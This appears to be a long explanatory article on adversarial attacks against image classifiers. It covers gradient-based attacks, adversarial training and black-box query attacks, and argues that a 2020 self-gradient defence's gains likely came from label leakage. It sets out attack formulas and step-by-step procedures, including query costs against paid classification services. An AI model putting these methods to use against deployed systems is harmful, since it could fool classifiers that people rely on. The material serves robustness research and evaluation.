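# Do adversarial attacks work by exploiting a network's gradients, and can a network that uses its own gradients resist them?

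## What is an input gradient, and how do attacks use it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the best-known case, described by Goodfellow and Papernot in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, a small calculated change to a photograph of a panda makes a neural network label it a gibbon with high confidence. Most attackers calculate the change from the network's input gradient, a list of numbers that show how fast the network's error changes as each colour value of each pixel increases. In 2020 Aboutalebi, Shafiee and Wong proposed that attacks work so well partly because attackers use the gradient while the network itself does not, and they built a network that computes its own gradient and takes it as an additional input.

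Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers, which researchers test on a few public image sets. CIFAR-10 has colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size in 100 classes. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has digits cropped from photographs of house fronts, and ImageNet has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. A CIFAR picture has three colour values per pixel, so the network receives it as 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, usually scaled between 0 and 1.

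### From a picture to a loss

A classifier passes those numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. At the end stands one raw score per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability.

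Training needs a single number for how wrong the network is on a given picture. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class k:

L = −log pₖ = −zₖ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The loss is about 0.41 if the first of the three classes is correct and about 2.41 if the third is. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over many labelled pictures.

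### One backward pass, two gradients

Training software computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight to find which way to adjust it. It does this by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the loss back towards the picture. At each layer, the software uses the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output to compute the derivatives with respect to the layer's weights and its input. It then passes the input derivative to the layer before. The first layer's input is the picture. Ordinary training doesn't need the derivative with respect to the picture, so it normally doesn't compute it, but *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient* notes that one more step of backpropagation supplies it. The 2015 paper builds a training method on that extra step.

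A single backward pass can compute both the weight gradient and the input gradient, and Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) used both in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. The weight gradient has one entry per weight, often millions in all, and training moves the weights against it to lower the loss. The input gradient of a CIFAR classifier has 3,072 entries. An attacker moves the picture along this gradient to raise the loss, without changing the weights.

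Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss in terms of the logits, which makes its content easier to see:

∂L/∂x = (pₖ − 1) · ∂zₖ/∂x + Σᵢ≠ₖ pᵢ · ∂zᵢ/∂x

With the probabilities above and the first class correct, the three logit gradients get weights of −0.33, +0.24 and +0.09. The combined gradient points away from the correct class and towards the other two, with more weight on the likelier one. But it can be misleadingly small. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, pₖ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so the whole gradient shrinks to almost nothing, however vulnerable the network is.

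Here, gradient flow means the passage of derivative information from the loss back through the network to the input. The phrase has an unrelated meaning in mathematics, where a gradient flow is a path x(t) that follows a gradient continuously in time, according to dx/dt = ∇F(x). Some work on attacks uses the mathematical sense. For example, *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) treats an attack as such a path, with the image confined to a small ball.

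### The one-step attack

A perturbation budget ε limits how much an attacker may change a picture, since an attacker with no limit could replace it entirely. In the most common version, the attacker may change every colour value by up to ε. On CIFAR pictures, ε is usually 8/255, or 8 steps on the 255-step scale that image files use for brightness.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, asked what the best change would be if the loss were a straight-line function of the picture. For a small change δ, the loss then rises by the sum of δᵢgᵢ over all inputs, where gᵢ is the i-th entry of the input gradient. Each term is largest when δᵢ uses the full budget and has the same sign as gᵢ. That gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

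x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

The attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry and ignores its size. Goodfellow and colleagues found that, with a budget of 0.1, this single step made a convolutional network misclassify 87.15% of preprocessed CIFAR-10 pictures.

The step is strong because many small changes add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs, in which every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and let ε be 8/255, about 0.031. The input gradient of this score is the list of weights. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, each input raises the score by about 0.00031, and together they raise it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96.

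If the attacker instead moves every input by the same amount but chooses the signs by coin flips, most contributions cancel. The expected change is zero, and its standard deviation is 0.00031 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The sign step produces a change √3,072, or about 55, times as large as that standard deviation. If the picture is 0.5 above the boundary between two classes, the sign step is more than enough to move it across, while random noise would need a fluctuation of about 29 standard deviations.

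The factor grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A classifier that takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, a size in use for ImageNet, has 268,203 inputs, and there the factor is about 518. (Goodfellow and colleagues drew from this arithmetic a wider claim, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, which other researchers dispute.)

FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass per picture. Even that can take a lot of computation with very large models, so *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the backward pass with a small linear model that estimates the input gradient from the network's internal activations.

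### Why one step is often not enough

A real network is not one weighted sum. Most image classifiers use the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones by zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off for a given picture. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) derives the consequence in a few lines. For a network with three layers of weights W and offsets b, the output is

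f(x) = W₃S₂(W₂S₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where S₁ and S₂ are diagonal matrices of ones and zeros that record which units are on. As long as that pattern stays the same, the S matrices are constants and f is linear, with slope W₃S₂W₂S₁W₁. The network thus cuts the space of possible pictures into regions. Within a region the input gradient of each logit is constant, and at the border, where some unit switches on or off, it jumps. (The gradient of the loss still drifts a little inside a region, because the softmax probabilities that weight the logit gradients change.) Two neighbouring regions could in principle share a slope, but *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites results that this happens only for a vanishingly small set of weights.

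A one-dimensional example shows how this affects an attacker. Let f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 1). Its slope is 0 below x = 0, 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and −1 above x = 1. At x = 0.9 the slope is positive, so an attacker who wants to raise f moves right. A single step of 0.5 crosses the border between linear regions at x = 1 and lands at 1.4, where f has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6. A step of 0.1 would have raised f to 1. Attackers often meet such borders in practice. In the experiments of *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), pictures and their FGSM versions lay in different linear regions, and there were more borders along the FGSM direction than along random ones.

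The obvious remedy is to take short steps and recompute the gradient after each. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, one step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∂L/∂x at xₜ))

Here α is the step size, smaller than ε, and Π is the projection, which pulls any value that has strayed beyond the budget back to its limit. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. "PGD-20" means 20 such steps, each with its own forward and backward pass. (Despite the word "descent", the attacker climbs the loss.)

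The loss surface has many peaks, and PGD could get stuck on a low one. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five pictures per data set. The runs ended at different places, but their final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that the experiment doesn't rule out rare, much higher peaks. The networks they examined also had gradients that an attacker could follow.

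The CW attack, introduced by Carlini and Wagner (2016) in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searches for the smallest change that makes the network output a class of the attacker's choosing. In its basic form, it has no fixed budget. It minimises the size of the change plus a constant, chosen by binary search, times a penalty. The penalty is the amount by which the highest competing logit still exceeds the logit of the chosen class. Using logits rather than probabilities avoids the vanishing gradient of a very confident softmax. Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties and found that the worst required changes about three times as large as the best. The worst was cross-entropy, the most common suggestion in earlier work. CW still relies on the input gradient at every step, but it takes the gradient of a different quantity.

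### What the attacker may know

All of these methods assume a white-box attacker, who has full access to the network's architecture and weights and can therefore run the backward pass. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, but can still mount a transfer attack by training a substitute network, computing adversarial examples with its gradients and submitting them to the target. Such examples often fool both networks. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), 800 queries to the target were enough to build a substitute, and the resulting examples fooled a commercial classifier from Amazon 96.19% of the time and one from Google 88.94% of the time. Those systems are old, and the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Carlini and Wagner gave results of this kind as their reason for treating white-box access as a realistic assumption.

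### Training on attacked pictures

The most successful defence so far uses the attack itself. In adversarial training, the developer attacks each training picture and then trains the network to give the attacked version its correct label. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a problem with two layers:

minimise over the weights θ: the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, k) over all δ within the budget ]

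The inner maximum is the attack, and PGD approximates it. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the result.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already developed a practical version of adversarial training that used FGSM and took little compute. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this training cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained with random changes of ±ε to each pixel, which left the error at 86.2%, as expected from the coin-flip arithmetic. But PGD still fooled networks trained against a single step, so researchers moved to training against PGD, the stronger attack.

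In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10. A network with ordinary training classified 95.01% of unaltered test pictures correctly and 0.00% under PGD-20. After adversarial training with seven PGD steps, the figures were 87.25% and 45.84%. Adversarial training took 5,418 minutes instead of 780, because K attack steps per picture multiply the computation by about K + 1. Their own method, which reuses the backward pass of training for the attack, reached 46.82% under PGD-20 after 785 minutes of training.

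### How far to trust a robustness figure

A network's robust accuracy is the share of pictures it still classifies correctly under attack. Any measured value is only an upper bound, because a better attack may succeed on pictures where the tested one failed. For example, a training method called defensive distillation had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it on 100% of the pictures.

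Gradient masking occurs when a defence's gradients vanish or mislead, so that gradient attacks fail even though harmful inputs still exist within the budget. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term and showed that a transfer attack can often get round the masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found masking in seven of nine defences from a single conference.

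Plain PGD is easy to fool by accident. Croce and Hein took one published CIFAR-10 defence and found that the gradient of its cross-entropy loss was zero for almost every input value. Dividing all its logits by a constant changes none of its decisions, yet it brought the gradient back and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. A fixed step size was the other weakness they identified. To take such choices out of the tester's hands they assembled AutoAttack, a battery of four attacks with fixed settings:

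- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm on a loss made from ratios of logit differences, which rescaling the logits cannot affect;
- FAB, a white-box attack that aims for the smallest harmful change;
- Square Attack, a black-box method that needs no gradients at all.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases the robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it fell by more than 10%. They presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest attack possible. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025) compared over 100 implementations of gradient attacks under equal computing budgets. They found that only a few stood out, and concluded that defences need testing against attacks other than the usual ones.

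AutoAttack is still the standard test of robustness, largely because of *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard that combines it with attacks designed for particular defences. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys the leaderboard's entries. The 98 CIFAR-10 models listed at a budget of 8/255 have a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. The most robust one reaches 75.28%, and it gets 93.6% on unaltered pictures, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Mean robust accuracy is 32.12% on CIFAR-100 at the same budget, and 46.69% on ImageNet at a smaller budget of 4/255.

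## What does the gradient hypothesis claim, and what evidence was offered for it?

In *Self-Gradient Networks*, Aboutalebi, Shafiee and Wong (2020) argued that an attacker has two things that the network under attack lacks. The first is access to the architecture, which lets the attacker check the network's answer to any picture in advance. Their extreme example is DeepFool, an attack that keeps pushing a picture along the gradient until the answer changes. The second is the gradient itself, which their argument is mostly about. Ordinary training gives the network pictures, and adversarial training gives it attacked pictures, but neither gives it the gradient that the attacker uses. Aboutalebi and colleagues thought it unlikely that a network would reconstruct the gradient from pictures alone. They called it "missing information", a gap in training that attacks directly exploit.

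In the abstract they posted in November 2020, Aboutalebi and colleagues called the use of gradients only "part of the reason" attacks work so well. They saw no way to take away the attacker's access to the architecture, since white-box attacks assume it. But they thought they could let the network use its own gradient, as the attacker already does. They expected this to help against black-box attackers too, since those attackers often work from a similar network.

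The argument is weakest where it moves from the fact that attackers use a network's gradient to the claim that the network fails because it doesn't have that gradient. The second claim needs its own evidence.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The hypothesis mixes at least three claims, and each could be true without the others.

According to the search claim, attackers succeed because they use the gradient to find harmful changes. They need some guide because such changes are rare among all those within the budget, as the coin-flip arithmetic shows. One could test the claim by comparing attackers who have the gradient with attackers who don't, on the same networks and with the same budget. The gradient matters a great deal if attackers without it mostly fail, but it only saves time if they fool the network on nearly the same pictures and just take longer.

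The steepness claim is that networks are vulnerable because their input gradients are large. For a linear model this is exactly right. Goodfellow and colleagues worked through logistic regression, a two-class model with a single score w·x + b, where the sign of the score decides the class. The fast gradient sign method is no approximation there. It finds the worst possible change, and that change moves the score towards the wrong class by

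ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A correctly classified picture is safe if and only if its score is further from zero than this amount. In the paper's example, the model told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and the attack raised the error to 99% at a budget of 0.25. For deep networks, the claim has to be tested by training them to have smaller gradients and checking whether they become more robust. The test has to include attacks that don't follow the loss gradient, because a very confident softmax can by itself make that gradient small. The claim doesn't depend on who has access to the gradient.

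The missing-information claim, which sets the 2020 paper apart, is that networks are vulnerable because they lack the gradient that the attacker has. If so, giving a network its gradient should make it more robust, even against an attacker who takes the addition into account, and should help more than the same amount of extra computation of some other kind. The search claim doesn't imply any of this, because the gradient an attacker uses to choose a change to the picture may not help the network choose a label.

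"Information" is also a slightly misleading word here. The logits and their gradients depend only on the picture and the weights, so a second pass that computes the gradients adds computation but no new facts about the picture. In principle, a big enough network could do the same computation in a single pass. Goodfellow and colleagues cited the universal approximation theorem, by which a network with one hidden layer and enough units can represent practically any function, including functions that resist attack. They added that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a function. The defensible version of the missing-information claim is that networks could compute something useful from their gradients, but that ordinary and adversarial training don't lead them to it.

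The true label, by contrast, does not follow from the picture and the weights. If it did, nobody would need to train classifiers. A network that receives the label therefore gets new information, which matters a lot for the one experiment that Aboutalebi and colleagues offered in direct support of their hypothesis.

### The experiment with the gradient as an extra input

They trained two versions of a Wide ResNet-28-10, a common image classifier with 28 layers and ten times the standard width, on CIFAR-10 with the PGD-based adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. One version received only the picture, while the other also received the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. They kept the other settings similar and tested both versions on unaltered pictures and on pictures altered by ten steps of PGD.

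| Input to the network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 85.7% | 45.1% |
| Picture and loss gradient | 92.1% | 82.4% |

Using the gradient raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points on unaltered pictures and by 37.3 points under attack. Aboutalebi and colleagues took this as clear support for their conjecture and as a sign that standard adversarial training fails to reconstruct the gradient.

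A gain of 37 points from one extra input is suspiciously large. The 82.4% result beats the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey, but that model was tested against AutoAttack, a much harder attack than ten steps of PGD. The version without the gradient scored 45.1% against the same ten-step PGD attack, though, so the choice of attack alone can't explain the 37-point gap.

Aboutalebi and colleagues also don't state in the main text whether they computed the extra gradient at the unaltered picture or at the attacked one, or whether the attacker accounted for the fact that changing the picture also changes the extra input. Both details affect the result. If PGD treated the extra input as a constant when it wasn't, the attack was following the slope of the wrong function, and the true robust accuracy could be well below 82.4%.

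### The extra input contains the answer

The problem is in the formula for the input gradient, which Croce and Hein write as a weighted sum of logit gradients. Each weight is the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to one logit zᵢ. The term log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) contributes the probability pᵢ, and the term −zₖ contributes −1 if i is the correct class and 0 otherwise. With yᵢ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class, the formula becomes a single sum:

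∂L/∂x = Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) · ∂zᵢ/∂x

The formula includes the label y, so anyone who computes this gradient has to supply it. Since every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, the weight on the correct class is always negative and the weights on the other classes are always positive.

In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the weights depend on the correct class as follows:

| Correct class | Weight on class 1 | Weight on class 2 | Weight on class 3 |
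|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.33 | +0.24 | +0.09 |
| 2 | +0.67 | −0.76 | +0.09 |
| 3 | +0.67 | +0.24 | −0.91 |

The picture and the network are the same in each row, and only the label differs. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so the loss gradient for any picture is one of ten vectors. Someone who has the network can compute all ten without knowing the correct label, see which one matches the extra input, and so identify the correct class. This works for any network, however badly it classifies the picture, as long as the ten vectors differ and rounding hasn't turned the gradient into zeros.

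Two classes and a linear score make the leak even plainer. Let z = w·x + b, let p be the predicted probability of class 1, and let y be 1 or 0. The input gradient is then

∂L/∂x = (p − y) · w

The factor p − y is negative if y is 1 and positive if y is 0, so the gradient points against w for class 1 and along w for class 0. Its sign at a single pixel is enough to identify the class. At any pixel with a positive weight, for example, a negative gradient means class 1. If an attacker changes a picture of class 1 until p drops to 0.1, the model's answer is wrong, but the gradient is −0.9w, and its sign still gives the right class. In the example with the 3s and 7s, classifying by this one sign would reduce the error from 99% to zero, and no attack on the picture could raise it.

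In the same example, the gradient of the score z does not involve the label. It is w for every picture, so it can't help a classifier tell pictures apart. In the linear case, then, the whole benefit of the extra input comes from the label, and the missing-information claim is false. A deep network's logit gradients change from picture to picture, so a label-free gradient could conceivably be useful to such a network.

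Engineers who work on privacy have found the same formula in split learning, where two organisations train one network together. The first holds the data and the lower layers, and the second holds the labels and the upper layers and passes gradients back. In *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) showed that, for two classes, the gradient passed back is (p − y) times the gradient of the logit. They observed that the logit gradients of any two examples form an acute angle, so the loss gradients point in broadly the same direction if the labels agree and in broadly opposite directions if they don't. Given the gradient of one example known to be positive, they could sort the others by label almost perfectly. On skin-cancer images with a convolutional network, their measure of leakage was about 1, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is complete recovery.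 Even the gradient at the first layer, one step of backpropagation away from the picture, leaked the label very consistently.

Gradients can also reveal labels when there are more classes. *Similarity-based Label Inference Attack against Training and Inference of Split Learning* (2022) notes that the sign of the gradient for the final layer's weights identifies the class. *ExPLoit* (2021) reports an attack on split learning that recovered CIFAR-10 labels with 99.96% accuracy. That attack used gradients from inside the network during training, so the figure doesn't directly apply to pixel gradients at test time. But the attack shows that gradients can reveal the labels of CIFAR-10, the dataset that Aboutalebi and colleagues used.

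### Would a network learn to use the leak?

The extra input contains the label, but that doesn't prove that the network found it. There is a precedent, though, for a network finding the label in a much fainter signal. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet classifier on pictures attacked with the fast gradient sign method. It then classified 76.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and between 86.2% and 88.7% of attacked ones. They called this label leaking. Their explanation is that the attacker uses the true label to compute the gradient, and a single step changes the picture so simply that the network can learn to recognise the change. When they trained and tested with a one-step attack that doesn't use the true label, the classifier was less accurate on attacked pictures (72.0% to 73.4%) than on unaltered ones (77.3%).

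In that experiment the network received only the signs of the gradient, mixed into the picture at a strength of a few brightness levels. Aboutalebi and colleagues supplied the gradient separately, so the label should have been easier to find. Their attacked pictures themselves probably leaked little about the label, because Kurakin and colleagues found that the effect disappears with many-step attacks such as PGD. The 2016 result also counts against the premise that a network gets nothing from the gradient in adversarial training, because the network can pick up quite a lot from it, at least with one-step attacks.

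*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes this explanation. It reports the same pattern of higher accuracy on attacked pictures even when the attacker had not used the true labels. It attributes the pattern to adversarial training itself, which can change the loss surface so that a step along the gradient lowers the loss instead of raising it. High accuracy alone is therefore not enough to diagnose a leak. The case against the 2020 experiment doesn't depend on high accuracy, because the label is in the formula.

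The pattern of the 2020 results fits a leak reasonably well. The size of the gradient depends on p − y, so the signal is strongest where the network is most wrong. In the linear example, a picture of class 1 with p = 0.99 has a gradient of −0.01w, and after the attack has pushed p to 0.1 the gradient is 90 times as large. A leak should therefore produce a modest gain on unaltered pictures, most of which the network gets right anyway, and a big gain under attack. But the missing-information claim also predicts a bigger gain under attack, so this pattern doesn't show which explanation is right.

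The score of 82.4% is some evidence that the network didn't fully use the leak, since perfect use would give nearly 100%. This isn't very surprising, because in a deep network the sign pattern for a class changes with the picture, and nothing in training shows the network how to decode it. The result could come from a partly decoded label, a real benefit from the rest of the gradient, or both.

### The authors' concession is a different objection

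Aboutalebi and colleagues acknowledged that the experiment was impractical, because the gradient of the loss can't be computed at test time without the target label, which the network doesn't have. This caveat doesn't deal with the leak.

They conceded that the method is impractical because it needs the label, and wrote that an approximation computed without the label should also improve the network. That assumes the experiment shows that gradients help, which the label leak puts in doubt. If the gain came from the label, a label-free substitute leaves out what produced it, and there is no reason to expect it to keep any of the 37 points.

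The network would also need the label to undo an attack using the gradient. The attacker moved the picture along the gradient, so a step back along it should restore the original, but the gradient depends on the label. In the two-class case, the gradient for class 1 is (p − 1)w and the gradient for class 0 is pw, which point in opposite directions. A step against the first makes the picture look more like class 1, and a step against the second makes it look more like class 0. Without the label, these two vectors don't show which step would undo the attack.

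The network that Aboutalebi and colleagues built next uses the gradient of the sum of all the logits, which needs no label. They reported 64.37% for it under the same ten-step attack, well below 82.4% but well above 45.1%. They also changed the architecture and the training, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the leak.

### A control that would separate the two

The simplest control is to run the network once, treat its top class as correct, and repeat the experiment with the loss gradient for that class, keeping everything else the same. In the two-class example, the sign of this gradient reveals only the model's own answer, so it indicates the wrong class whenever the model is wrong. If robust accuracy stayed near 82.4% against an attacker who accounts for the extra input, the result would support the missing-information claim. If it fell back to about 45%, the label would be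 the likely source of the gain. Kurakin and colleagues recommended the same substitution when generating attacks, to stop the attacks from leaking labels.

Their results also show why this control shouldn't stand alone. They trained several ImageNet networks on different one-step attacks and tested each against the fast gradient sign method with the true label. At a budget of 4 brightness steps the accuracies were:

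| Label used for the attacks in training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| No attacks in training | 39.0% |
| True label | 82.8% |
| Predicted label | 42.0% |
| Random label | 75.4% |
| Least likely label | 75.1% |

Training with a random or least likely label kept most of the benefit, so the predicted label was just a poor choice. Someone who saw only the first three rows would instead credit the true label with nearly the whole benefit. A sudden drop in the gradient experiment could mislead in the same way.

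A better version would supply the gradients for all ten labels at once. The network would still receive the gradient for the true label, as it did from Aboutalebi and colleagues, but nothing would mark that gradient as the true label's.

The nearest existing experiment is in *Introspective Learning* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2022). *Introspective Learning* took trained CIFAR-10 classifiers and computed, for each picture and each of the ten labels, how the final layer's weights would have to change if that label were correct. A small second network received these gradients and gave the final answer. On unaltered pictures, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 barely changed, going from 91.02% to 90.93%. Prabhushankar and AlRegib had predicted this, reasoning that the gradients add nothing new for pictures like those in training. On pictures with blur, noise and other corruptions, accuracy rose from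 67.89% to 71.4%. The gain was 2.84 points for a network trained on adversarial images, and only 0.04 points for one trained with AugMix, a strong method of varying the training pictures.

So gradients computed without the label can help a classifier somewhat, at least when the images differ from those in training. But 3.5 points is much less than 37, and the two experiments differ in important ways. Prabhushankar and AlRegib used gradients with respect to weights, not pixels, and the corruptions in their tests were not chosen by an attacker to exploit the network's weaknesses.

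## Do attacks need the gradient?

Researchers have in effect tested the search claim, that attackers succeed because the gradient guides their search, by withholding the gradient and varying what else attackers can see. Some attackers see the network's score for every class, some see only the winning label, and some never query the network.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who can read the scores can measure slopes by trial. The obvious method is to nudge one colour value, query the network again and note the change. But for a picture of 299 by 299 pixels, a single gradient would then cost at least 268,203 queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used random directions instead. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), adds a little random noise σu to the picture and queries the network,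 then subtracts the same noise and queries again. After n such pairs, the estimate is

g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

Here P is the probability of the class the attacker wants, and each uᵢ is a fresh list of normally distributed random numbers. Each bracket is roughly 2σ times the slope of P along uᵢ, so the weight on uᵢ is positive if moving in that direction raises P and negative if it lowers P. Over many pairs the random parts cancel, leaving an estimate of the gradient. The attacker then runs ordinary PGD with the signs of this estimate.

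Ilyas and colleagues tested this on Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, changing each pixel value by at most 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps. They got the network to output a wrong class, chosen at random in advance, for 99.2% of 1,000 pictures. The median attack took 11,550 queries, about 4% of the number needed to estimate the gradient once pixel by pixel.

Such a rough estimate is good enough because small advantages add up over many inputs, as they do in the one-step attack. Suppose the attacker spent all 11,550 queries on one estimate for a weighted sum whose weights all have the same size. The estimate would get only about 56% of the signs right, compared with 50% for random guessing. But over 268,203 inputs, a step along those signs would still move the score by about 60 times the standard deviation of the change from a step with random signs. A step along the exact signs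 would move it by 518 times that standard deviation.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used a closely related method called SPSA, whose random directions consist of +1s and −1s. They attacked an ordinary ImageNet network, changing each pixel value by at most 2 brightness steps, and varied how many directions the attacker tries before each update to the picture. With 256 directions per update, the network still classified 29% of the pictures correctly. With 2,048 it got 2% right, and with 8,192 it got none. NES gave almost identical figures. An attack that measures one pixel value at a time did much worse, with the network still classifying 10% of the pictures correctly even at the largest setting.

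### Random search

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, didn't estimate slopes at all. Their attack, which is the black-box part of AutoAttack, works as follows:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and colour channel, add or subtract the full budget at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and set all its pixels, separately for each colour, to the upper or lower limit of the budget.
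3. Query the network. Keep the square if it reduces the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, until the network's answer changes.

With the same budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries per picture, the random-search attack fooled a ResNet-50 on every picture that the network had classified correctly. It took 73 queries on average, with a median of 11. On the same network, a leading attack that estimates the gradient did worse, needing 727 queries on average and failing on 1.4% of the pictures.

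The squares account for much of the speed. Convolutional networks process a picture in small square patches, and a solid square completely changes more of those patches than the same number of scattered pixels would. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the changes at random and gave each one its own sign, the attack needed an average of 401 queries instead of 73, though it still never failed.

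### Attacks with only the label

Many deployed systems return a label without any scores. These are much harder to attack, because a small change to the picture usually leaves the label unchanged and the attacker learns nothing from the query. Small changes alter the label only near the boundary between two classes.

The Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) therefore starts on the far side of that boundary, with a picture of random noise that the network misclassifies. At each step it tries a random sideways move at constant distance from the original picture, then a small move towards the original. It keeps the result only if the network still misclassifies it. The picture moves along the boundary and gradually gets closer to the original.

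The changes it finds are about as small as those from gradient attacks. On a CIFAR-10 network, the median squared change per colour value was 5.6 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ for DeepFool and 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the CW attack. On a ResNet-50 for ImageNet it was about a third larger than DeepFool's. But the cost was enormous. DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes per picture, while the Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million forward passes to converge. (It needs far fewer if the attacker only wants a change that people won't notice.)

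*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) reduced the number of queries by searching only directions in which every colour value moves by the same amount, up or down. It measures how far the picture must move in the current direction before the label changes. It then flips the signs in one block of the picture and queries the new direction at that same distance. If the network still gives the right answer, RayS rejects the flip after that single query, because the flip can't have shortened the distance. If the network errs, RayS searches for the new, shorter distance. The blocks start large and become smaller. RayS fooled the ImageNet ResNet-50 on 99.8% of pictures, with 574 queries on average.

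*ADBA* (2024), a later label-only attack, reduces the number of queries further by comparing two directions at the same distance, without locating the exact boundary along either.

### The price in queries

Three of these groups attacked Inception v3 with a budget of 0.05, so their results can be compared fairly directly. Ilyas and colleagues always aimed at a particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any error.

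| Attack | What the attacker sees | Goal | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | all class probabilities | chosen class | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| NES variant | top label and its probability | chosen class | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| NES variant | top label only | chosen class | 90% | 2.7 million |
| Square Attack | all class scores | any error | 99.7% | 24 |
| RayS | top label only | any error | 98.9% | 370 |

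What the attacker can see barely affects the success rate but greatly affects the number of queries. Ilyas and colleagues cited a commercial image classifier that charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that 2018 price, the median NES attack would cost about $22 and the label-only version about $6,500. The service's operator could also notice or limit that many queries. But an attacker who only wants to cause some error on an undefended network needs a median of 24 forward passes, hardly more than a gradient attack would use.

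### One robust network, with and without its gradient

Almost any competent attack succeeds against an undefended network, so an adversarially trained network is a better test of the differences between attacks. Chen and Gu ran a range of attacks on one such network, trained on CIFAR-10, that classified 87.4% of unaltered pictures correctly. They used 1,000 test pictures and gave every attack a budget of 0.031, or roughly 8/255. The attacks without gradients could make up to 40,000 queries per picture.

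| Attack | What the attacker uses | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | gradient of the cross-entropy loss | 50.6% |
| PGD, 100 steps | gradient of the CW loss | 51.5% |
| SignHunter | scores, to estimate gradient signs | 50.9% |
| Square Attack | scores | 52.7% |
| RayS | label | 54.0% |
| HSJA | label | 76.8% |
| SignOPT | label | 85.1% |

PGD with the full gradient lowered accuracy by 36.8 percentage points. RayS, which uses only the network's predicted labels, lowered it by 33.4 points, about nine tenths as much. The result was similar on a second robust network, where accuracy was 56.3% under PGD and 57.3% under RayS.

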